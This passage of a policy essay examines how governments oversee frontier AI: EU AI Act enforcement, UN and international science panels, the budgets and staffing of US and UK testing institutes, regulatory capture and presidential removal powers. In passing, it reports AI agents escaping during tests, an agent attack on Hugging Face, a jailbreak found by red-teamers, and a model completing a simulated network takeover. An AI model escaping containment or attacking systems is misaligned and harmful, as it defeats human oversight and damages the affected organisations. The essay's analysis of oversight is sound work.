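If the Commission opens a case over the summer's incidents, the companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers believe the exemption covers the incidents, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped during tests.

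A Commission official disagrees. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the official says that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, the Commission could act after an escape but would have a weaker claim to check the containment of a model still being tested, although the August requests covered that too.

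The Act offers some support for a broader reading. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold, which can be long before release, so the legislators evidently did not want the Commission to wait until a model was on sale. But this argument is weaker for a purely internal model, like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. If the courts accept the narrow reading, the Commission would have no power to act on an alert about such a model.

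### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General proposed them from more than 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, voted against, as did Paraguay.

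The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, excluding military uses. Each year it writes a summary report for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments and other interested groups. The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe the probable effects of different policies but can't tell governments which to choose. The first report was due at the Geneva meeting in July 2026, less than five months after the members were appointed.

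This panel isn't backed by a regulator, so it can't demand documents from a company or have a model tested. It may be most useful to the many countries without their own AI institute. Their officials would otherwise depend on assessments by the companies or by the governments of the US, China and Britain.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where governments backed a review of the science under Bengio's leadership. An interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. About 100 experts contribute to each full report. Some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominate representatives who comment on the drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide the final text.

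The International AI Safety Report describes the range of opinion where experts disagree, rather than a negotiated compromise. In 2025 it reported that some experts considered losing control of AI implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw it as a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity. This is more honest than a vague sentence that everyone could sign, but a minister who reads it still does not know how many experts hold each view or which have the better evidence.

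The report makes no policy recommendations. Scientists can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon, but they have no special authority to decide how much of that risk is worth taking for faster medical research. Leaving out recommendations also allows governments that want strict rules and governments that want none to support the same report. The 2025 edition described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that prove unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, it may be too late. The report leaves governments to judge which mistake would be worse.

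An annual report is also hard to keep current. OpenAI announced striking results for its o3 model in December 2024, after the first full report was finished, so Bengio, as chair, added a note about them. He and his colleagues published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025. The second full report came out too early to cover the attack on Hugging Face five months later.

### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

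The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988, gives governments much more control over the wording. Scientists write its long reports, but delegates from the member governments must approve each summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. A government that has approved a sentence can't easily dispute it later in climate negotiations. The scientists can reject wording that contradicts the full report, but they can't stop delegates from deleting an inconvenient finding. In 2014 the Harvard economist Robert Stavins complained that governments had removed nearly three-quarters of the summary's text on international cooperation, his field, although his full chapter survived. Each round of reports also takes five to eight years. If an AI panel worked this way, a few governments with large AI industries could delete findings about their own companies,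 and the models it assessed would be obsolete by the time its reports came out.

### Should the authority have to answer?

| Body | Access to AI models | Choice of questions | Right to publish | Must the authority answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Only if the Commission appoints a member to evaluate a model | AI Office requests, plus members' own initiatives | The secretariat publishes opinions, except for confidential or strategic material | The AI Office must act on an alert or close it, but need not explain a closure |
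| UN scientific panel | None | The panel, within a non-military mandate | Yes, in an annual report | No |
| International AI Safety Report | None by right | The chair and writers, within an agreed scope | Yes, and the writers control the text | No |
| IPCC | None, since its subject is climate | Governments approve the outline | Governments must approve the summary | No, although they have approved the findings |

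None of these bodies can make an authority follow its advice, or even make it explain publicly why it did not. The same would apparently be true of the Advisory Board in the Sanders–Casar bill, and drug regulators can overrule their expert committees too. Critics conclude that governments will use scientists for prestige and ignore them when their advice is expensive to follow. The IPCC's history gives this view some support. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since its first report in 1990, though they might have risen faster without the IPCC.

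One remedy would be to make the scientists' votes binding, so that an alert from 31 members automatically suspended a model. But unelected scientists would then be deciding how much risk the public should accept, and governments and companies would care much more about who was on the panel. For example, the votes of a committee that advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention help to determine which vaccines insurers must cover, and in June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members and chose replacements. Keeping the votes advisory might not protect the panel, though. The US Environmental Protection Agency dismissed its entire Science Advisory Board in January 2025.

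EU law is a further obstacle to making a panel's votes binding. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU's top court has limited how far the Commission can hand discretionary powers to outside bodies. Deciding whether to take a widely used model off the market involves a great deal of discretion, so a developer would have good grounds to challenge a binding vote.

A duty to respond would avoid most of these problems. The British government must reply to the annual progress report of the Climate Change Committee, its independent adviser on emissions, by 15 October each year. The European Systemic Risk Board, which looks for threats to the financial system, can issue recommendations that recipients must follow or justify ignoring. These duties do not guarantee good policy, and officials can write evasive replies. But a published refusal gives legislators and journalists something specific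 to question, and if the danger later proves real, they can see who dismissed the warning and why.

The Commission could introduce such a duty for qualified alerts without reopening the AI Act, by amending its own implementing regulation with the usual involvement of the member states. It already has to give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for documents, and it's hard to see why closing an alert should require less. The Commission would need to delay publication, since an alert might describe a weakness attackers could exploit. Limiting the delay to perhaps 60 days, extendable only while the weakness remained unfixed, would stop the Commission from keeping an embarrassing alert secret indefinitely.

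EU legislators could also let an alert trigger an evaluation automatically, while leaving the Commission to decide on any restrictions. The scientists would then decide only whether a danger deserves investigation, which they are qualified to judge. Such evaluations would probably be rare because an alert needs 31 votes, but each would take the AI Office's testers away from other work.

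## Do governments have the staff, money and access?

An alert that triggers an evaluation helps only if the government has people who can carry out the evaluation. Most leading AI developers are American, but the US government's testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Neither body can force a company to hand over a model.

### From AISI to CAISI to CAISSI

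The American centre has had three names in three years. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate. The institute attracted well-known specialists. Cooper (2024) reported in *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* that Paul Christiano would lead its AI safety work. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit from which METR later split off.

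At that time the government could also require companies to provide information. *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests* (Boak, 2024) described a mandate under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The mandate required developers of major AI systems to share safety test results with the Commerce Department. Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025, and the centre has since depended on what companies agree to provide.

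In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* quotes his complaint about regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI still tested American models for dangerous abilities, but it also had to assess foreign systems and the state of international competition. After the executive order on "Super Intelligence" in September 2026, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page lists its duties, which now include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

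The centre had trouble keeping a director in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April and left within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House removed him after realising where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned in July after three months. Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason, but Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, cites an official who said the appointment was interim from the start. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since run the centre as well.

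Burns's removal may have done more lasting damage than Fall's departure. Many skilled testers have worked for AI companies, and few will leave a well-paid post for a government job they could lose within days because of that experience.

### The halt in published reports

In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). White House officials then told CAISI to take the announcement down, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. In June, a few days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments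 of models while agencies implemented the order, though testing continued internally. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The halt was partial. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. In October the centre also helped to write *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents get out of control during training or testing. (CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps to protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.) Neither document reports how a new American model performed in tests.

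The public can't easily find out from the new testing programme either. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, Cairncross's office declined in November to produce key documents about the programme, despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them.

### Who does the centre report to?

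Formally, CAISI belongs to NIST and answers to the Commerce Department. In November, however, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two anonymous former officials who said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could soften findings the industry dislikes. Others think a centre closer to the president might get more attention and money. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions.

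An outsider would struggle to tell which side is right without a published rule on who may see or change a draft. The arrangement could be harmless if the White House only wants early notice of a dangerous model, but it would be more serious if staff needed approval before warning another agency or a company.

A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would put the centre into law, so that a commerce secretary acting alone could no longer abolish it or change its basic duties. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, and that Congress provided up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called the new figure "insufficient". He proposed one amendment for $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many "critical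 technical experts" the centre may hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

Even $20 million would not be guaranteed, because an authorisation only permits spending and Congress still has to appropriate the money each year. The bill will also lapse in early January unless both houses pass it.

### What the British institute can do with more

Britain founded its institute at about the same time as the United States did, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It received £240 million from the government that year and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised another £120 million in October. If spread over three years, that would raise the annual budget by about 60%. Professional Security's *Budget comments* also mentions £40 million for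 a separate National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue agents.

The institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. With a technical allowance, it has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, well above normal civil service pay for similar grades. Its researchers have priority on national supercomputers, so they can run large experiments without asking a developer for computing time.

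In April 2026, the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not prove that Mythos could take over a well-protected company's network. The test gave other governments an independent measurement of a model that Anthropic had kept from the public.

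In the same month the institute examined the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. After about six hours of work, its expert testers found a jailbreak that made the model comply with every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards. The institute relied on OpenAI for a copy of the final version, but the one it received had a configuration fault, so it could not confirm that the new safeguards worked.

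British law does not require developers to submit models for testing. The institute works under agreements with the companies, which have cooperated partly because its testers are good enough to be useful to them. Their cooperation would be least certain if a bad result threatened a profitable release.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission has legal powers that the British institute lacks, but probably fewer people who could use them on a frontier model. Its AI Office had a little over 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, policy officers and whole teams that fund research or encourage businesses to adopt AI. Even if all 125 had worked only on the companies that received its requests in August 2026, there would have been about four staff per company.

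EU institutions normally hire only citizens of member states, which rules out many experienced testers in Britain and the United States. The institutions' formal recruitment competitions can also take a year or more. To help make up for this, the Commission put out a tender in 2025 worth about €9 million for technical help in assessing risks such as cyberattack and loss of control. Contractors can build and run tests, but officials still need to know enough to specify the right ones and recognise a weak report.

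### Comparing public budgets with company spending

A developer at the FRONTIER Act's highest spending threshold spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI. CAISSI's annual budget is 0.3% of that. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $37 million a day. At that rate, it spent the equivalent of CAISSI's annual budget in under seven hours.

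An examiner does not need to spend as much as a developer. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes vehicles into walls and publishes the results. The agency does not need a car factory to do this. But at $20 a trial, the 30,000 trials needed to support a failure limit of 1 in 10,000 would still cost $600,000 for one model and one kind of behaviour. Testing 40 models a year this way would cost $24 million, more than twice CAISSI's budget, not including staff pay.

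Pay is the other large cost. Most federal employees cannot earn more than about $200,000. Leading AI companies commonly advertise more than $300,000 for research engineers, plus shares, and experienced researchers can earn several times as much. Suppose a government tester costs $300,000 a year, including pension, office and equipment. CAISSI could afford 33 testers if it spent nothing on computing. The British institute shows that talented people will accept a lower salary for work they consider important, though they may not stay long.

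A government with weak capacity can still intervene, as the Trump administration did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* quotes five senators who called the government's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warned that it could drive customers to Chinese models. OpenAI is among the companies that want CAISSI to have more resources, and a developer facing possible restrictions has good reason to prefer officials who can tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

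### What can examiners see?

CAISSI can evaluate Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 without permission because anyone can download their weights. It needs an agreement to evaluate American companies' closed models, so it can inspect some foreign models more thoroughly than domestic ones.

Most outside testers of a closed model can only send requests and read the answers, much as a customer would, though sometimes with the safeguards switched off. If they had the weights, they could also study the model's internal calculations and retrain a copy to check for abilities it normally hides or refuses to use. Developers are reluctant to send the weights elsewhere because anyone who stole a copy would have the model. Testers can instead work on a secure computer at the company's premises, but then the company controls the equipment and can see which tests they run.

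Internal logs matter even more for agents, because an examiner who does not see every step may miss a serious mistake on the way to a correct result. Sayash Kapoor of the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that older tests checked only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. When an agent works inside a company, only the company has the records of its steps. In September, ten members of the House wrote that Congress cannot rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

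Companies may also learn of an incident late or be slow to report it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* says that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days afterwards, and that Google took about four months to confirm one involving its Gemini model. Both intervals are far longer than the attack on Hugging Face lasted, though the article's writer is an executive at a security company, which has a commercial interest in the problem. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends but does not require that companies keep evidence and notify the government.

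**Security clearances.** NIST describes CAISI's evaluations as unclassified, whereas the NSA's new cyber test is secret. Civilian testers without clearance may not know which step in making a biological weapon defence officials consider hardest, so they may test a model on the wrong one. A top-secret clearance investigation can take most of a year, and foreign citizens, who make up a large part of the US AI workforce, are generally ineligible. The developer's staff need clearances too. Otherwise officials may be able to tell a company that its model failed but not how, which its engineers need to know to fix it.

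**Time before release.** Even the full 30 days under Executive Order 14409 may be too short. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of some models to a few days, compared with several months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the paper that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. Testers also need time to prepare before they receive a model, because an agent with new tools may require new test environments. They often receive an early version that the developer is still changing, so some results may be out of date by the release.

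### Ways to build capacity

Higher pay would be the simplest way to attract testers. Congress already lets financial regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission set salaries outside the general federal scale, because they compete with banks and law firms for staff. If CAISI paid 50 experts $350,000 each instead of $200,000, the extra cost would be $7.5 million a year, which is small beside the companies' budgets but three-quarters of the centre's own. Higher salaries would still not match the shares that companies give their staff, and they would do little to reassure recruits who fear being dismissed because of where they used to work.

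Secondments can bring in people faster. Under a 1970 law, federal agencies can borrow staff from universities, certain non-profits and federally funded research centres for up to two years, and can usually extend the loan by two more. These experts bring current knowledge and can keep their permanent jobs. But the agency has to train a replacement when an expert leaves, and the scheme does not cover employees of ordinary companies, who have much of the experience of building frontier models. Including them would bring in that experience but would also create conflicts of interest.

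Congress is also considering Representative Vince Fong's BRIDGE AI Act, which would create a pilot programme to bring AI specialists into CISA from national laboratories, research centres, universities and private companies, according to Executive Gov. This could help the agency, which lost about a third of its workforce in 2025. However, CISA mainly defends networks, so its recruits would be better placed to limit the damage from a rogue agent than to examine a model before release. Special hiring rules can also take years to produce staff. Congress authorised a separate pay and recruitment system for cybersecurity experts at CISA's parent department in 2014, but the department didn't open it until 2021.

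A levy on developers could pay for more testers and more computing. A 0.6% charge on AI spending would cover the $100 million a year that Obernolte proposed for CAISSI, if five companies each spent $3.3 billion a year. Banks already pay for much of their federal supervision this way. The income would grow with the industry and could continue through budget disputes, provided the law let the centre keep the money without an annual vote. But a levy wouldn't raise the federal pay limit or shorten security checks, and an agency funded by a few companies may worry about losing one of them.

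The national laboratories would help most with secrecy, because their scientists have security clearances. Contractors run nearly all of them, so most of their employees are not on federal pay scales. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has already worked with Anthropic to test whether Anthropic's models reveal dangerous nuclear information. A civilian tester could not lawfully have judged that alone. In August NIST signed a memorandum with the department's Office of Science to cooperate on AI, as Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported. That office oversees mainly civilian research, so the agreement does not by itself give CAISI access to the weapons laboratories. The laboratories' staff also know much more about weapons than about training frontier models, and testing would compete with their existing work.

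None of these measures gives examiners a right to see a model. The government could gain some access as a customer. NIST lists an agreement under which the centre helps the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, to evaluate AI systems at the time of purchase. Officials could refuse to buy a model unless its developer allowed a thorough examination. This would work on a company that wants federal contracts, but it would not cover a research model the company never intends to sell.

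The government would need a law that compels access to those models during development. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, comes close, but it would give that access to the Energy Department. If the weights went to CAISSI instead, the centre would first need money for machines secure enough to store and run them. Otherwise it would become an attractive target for the foreign hackers that the examinations are meant to guard against.

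## How can the examiners be kept independent?

If CAISSI could inspect the weights of every frontier model, its examiners would come under pressure from two sides. The companies would want favourable findings and might later offer the examiners jobs. The president's staff might want a finding made milder to help an ally or harsher to hurt an opponent. Protecting examiners from one side can leave them more exposed to the other. For example, a fixed term stops a president from dismissing an honest examiner, but it also keeps in place one who has come to favour the industry.

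### How industries influence their regulators

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of regulatory capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Firms want the state's help because it has a power to compel people that they lack. They may seek subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back rival products, or help in fixing prices. In the early 1930s, for example, when railways were losing freight to lorries, Texas and Louisiana set a load limit of 7,000 pounds for lorries that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for lorries that served only one.

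The public puts up with such rules because each person loses so little. Stigler estimated that quotas on imported oil cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 each. That was too little for most people to organise against, while the oil companies had a great deal to lose.

Stigler describes industries that influence regulators through political strength, but a company can also influence a regulator by controlling what the regulator knows. Officials who don't understand a technology ask those who do, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the technology companies supplying this expertise have interests of their own. A developer can mislead an examiner without lying, by leaving out an awkward result or handing over so many logs that nobody finds the important one.

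Regulators may also come to share the industry's outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. After years of talking to engineers who regard jailbreaks as an unavoidable nuisance, testers may stop reporting them as failures, even if no company has asked them to. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he predicted that the commission would increasingly take the "business and railroad view of things."

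### What would prove capture?

Writers on regulation often cite Olney's letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected. They think people allege capture far too readily, often just because an industry gained from a rule. They set a three-part standard of proof. The accuser must say what the public interest requires, specifically enough that others could show the claim is wrong. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

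Few cases meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture. They say the closest is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which according to Stigler had not let in a new trunk airline since 1938. But they consider the proof incomplete even there. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding".

Executive Order 14409 shows how hard it is to prove capture. Trump signed a narrower version than first planned, reportedly after calls from technology leaders, which is some evidence for the second and third parts of the test. But he may have wanted a weaker order anyway, and anyone alleging capture would still have to show that the public needed the stronger one. On this evidence, the companies influenced the order, but there isn't enough to conclude that they captured the process.

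Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. It is "weak" if the public still gains from the regulation, and "strong" if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. They add a category that Stigler largely neglected, "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules loosened or left unenforced. Capture of an AI examiner would probably be of this kind, with the examiner passing models that should fail.

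A standard that counts examiners as captured only if a company planned it suits a historian or a prosecutor better than a legislator designing an agency. A tester who slowly adopts the engineers' outlook would not meet that standard, but the public would be no safer than if a company had planned it. Congress can guard against such influence without accusing anyone, just as courts need no proof of corruption to bar a judge from hearing his brother's case.

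### What is known about AI companies' influence

The most detailed evidence comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024: two with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, and ten with members of think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, four of them European. They showed interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

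Agenda-setting by companies, which means steering officials towards some questions and away from others, came up in 15 interviews. A company might present AI as a race with China, for example, or publish a voluntary safety policy that legislators then use as their starting point. Direct lobbying came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in ten and control of information in nine. One interviewee who had worked in Congress said companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating the military with its own statistics.

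Most interviewees were more worried about weak regulation, or none, than about rules that shut out competitors. Most also thought the industry had not captured US policy. The sample was small and not random, and it included nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The counts therefore show what informed outsiders noticed, not how well each method works. There was also hardly any AI regulation to capture when the interviews took place.

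Newer evidence points the same way but has limits. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), looked for signs of industry influence in news articles published around major international AI events. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that they found 27 patterns, and compares the companies' techniques to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. A study of press coverage can only find influence that journalists noticed. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), an online review of the companies' public positions, found that they favour building up government capacity, though its author suspects that they oppose regulation more strongly in private.

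Lobbying budgets are a poor guide to how much companies lobby on AI. Meta spent about $91 million on federal lobbying between 2020 and early 2025, and Anthropic about $1.4 million, but Meta also lobbies on privacy, competition and children's safety. Wei and colleagues cite figures for AI lobbyists alone. Their number rose by 120% in 2023, and 85% of them worked for industry.

People also move between the companies and government. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the British institute, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. Geoffrey Irving moved the other way, working at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming the British institute's research director. These moves do not show that anyone gave a company favourable treatment.

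### Who is both qualified and independent?

Most people who can examine a frontier model have worked for an AI company, accept its money or free computing, or might like to work there. The government has to trust people with a reason to be lenient, or exclude them all and rely on examiners who may not recognise a misleading test. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees compared the situation to nuclear power in the 1950s, when there were few credible experts outside the industry. Another asked a group of academics who were all critical of corporate influence whether they had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had.

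The hope of a job in industry may make an examiner more lenient or tougher. In a 2018 study of American patent examiners, the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who left for firms defending accused companies had generally been tougher in court, possibly to show off their skill. AI testers could have either incentive, because a company's security team would want to hire the person who found the jailbreak everyone else missed, while its lobbyists would prefer someone who had been easy to deal with.

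**Cooling-off periods.** A federal employee who leaves can usually take a job with a company he dealt with, but he may never represent it before the government on a specific matter he handled personally. The law is stricter for a bank's senior examiner, who can't work for that bank for a year after leaving. A similar rule for AI examiners would let them work for other employers, but an examiner who had tested models from all five of the largest developers would be shut out of all five. A general ban would deter recruits unless the government paid them during it. If CAISSI had 33 testers and a third left each year, paying those who left $200,000 each would cost $2.2 million a year, more than a fifth of its budget.

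**Divestment.** Federal officials generally may not work on matters that affect their own investments, so a tester with shares in a developer must sell them or stay out of cases involving that developer. Shares in private AI companies are hard to sell because the company often has to approve the buyer or organise the sale. The tester may therefore need help from the company he is about to examine. The law lets officials postpone the tax on a required sale, but it excludes temporary experts, whom an AI institute is likely to need.

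**Disclosure.** Publishing an examiner's conflict of interest is easy, but it may not reduce the bias. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. They exaggerated more when the volunteers knew about this incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The volunteers didn't discount the advice enough. Disclosure is more useful to an official who can remove the examiner from the case.

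A panel can hear from industry insiders without letting them vote. If three of nine members have company ties and everyone votes, those three need only two of the other six for a majority. If they can explain the evidence but not vote, a decision needs four of the six independent members. The insiders would still influence the result by choosing what to explain. The EU's scientific panel admits former company employees but not current ones, which may be the strictest rule that is practical in such a small field.

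Universities could train more people who are independent of the companies, but researchers often depend on industry for the computing power to study large models. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and better access to computing. Private donors don't fully solve the problem because they may have ties to the companies too. Dustin Moskovitz, for example, has paid for much of the research on AI risk and was an early investor in Anthropic. Multi-year public grants would be safer, but they would take years to produce experienced examiners.

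For the next few years, the most practical combination looks like a ban on examiners joining a company they have just examined, compulsory sale of their shares, and panels on which insiders can't vote. Assigning and paying examiners centrally, as in the Gujarat audits, would also help, but it wouldn't stop them from hoping for a job at the company. Examiners also need protection from industries other than AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies threatened by AI could push a central regulator to be too strict.

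Government officials may apply rules against company ties unevenly. The White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI over his past at Anthropic, but in 2025 it had given David Sacks, a technology investor, a waiver to advise on AI policy while he still held some AI investments. The two jobs were different, but the cases show how such rules can let politicians choose which ties disqualify someone.

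### What the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*

For 90 years, Congress could protect the heads of some agencies by letting the president remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving any of the reasons the law allowed. He told them instead that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

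Slaughter lost *Trump v. Slaughter* in the Supreme Court by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who use it for him must answer to him, and he must be able to dismiss them at will. The majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld Federal Trade Commission members' protection from such dismissal.

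An agency uses executive power when it enforces a law against private parties, for example by writing binding rules, judging cases or suing companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions without cause. The same would almost certainly apply to members of an agency that granted or refused AI licences.

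The Federal Reserve is the exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, the Court kept the protection for the central bank's governors. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, explains that the majority placed the Federal Reserve among bodies that do not exercise executive power. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, stresses the long tradition of independent monetary policy, but an AI regulator has no such tradition.

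The ruling changes little for most of the AI bills, because they already give power to officials the president can dismiss, such as the Secretary of Energy or the new Secretary in the Sanders–Casar bill. It matters more for the independent oversight body that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023. Congress could still create such a body and call it independent, but the president could replace its leaders for refusing a licence to a favoured company.

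### What Congress could still protect

The Court did not decide whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officials from removal. A chief AI examiner appointed by the Secretary of Commerce for a fixed term would be one such official. The Court has twice accepted limits on removing certain officials appointed by department heads, but the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have weakened those precedents. Jones Day says litigants could also use the decision to argue that civil servants fall under the president's removal power. Testers may therefore keep their job protection for now, but a statute that depends on it could fail in court.

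Congress can also regulate how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring Senate approval of more officials, a minimum number of members present for a vote, or more than a simple majority to pass a decision. On a five-member licensing commission with three members from the president's party, a four-vote rule would require at least one opposition vote. But the president could dismiss both opposition members and leave their seats empty. The three remaining members could not reach four votes, so every new model would be either delayed or approved by default, depending on what the law required when the commission made no decision.

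A third possibility is an examiner who works for Congress. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes the majority's statement that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". The Government Accountability Office is an example. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. Because of that removal rule, the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that he can't exercise executive power. A similar AI office could test models and publish the results, but it could not grant a licence or order a company to withdraw a model.

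This division of labour has some merit. An examiner protected from the president would establish the facts, and an official the president can dismiss would decide what to do about them. If the law required that official to answer the findings in public, a president who overrode them would have to do so openly. Congress would need to guarantee the examiner's office access to models, perhaps by making access a condition of every licence.

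But the companies lobby Congress too, and Congress would control the office's budget. The majority in *Slaughter* warned that freedom from the president often brings only "increased subservience to congressional direction". Freedom from politicians in general does not solve the problem either. Carpenter and Moss observe that officials often weaken regulation after becoming more independent of the legislature.

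### What the law requires of advisory committees

Scientists who only advise don't exercise executive power, so *Slaughter* affects them less. Their main legal protection is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which generally applies when the president, an agency or a statute sets up a group to advise the executive branch and at least one member is not a regular federal employee. It would cover the Sanders–Casar Advisory Board unless Congress exempted it, but it doesn't cover the Super Intelligence Force, because all of the Force's members are federal officials.

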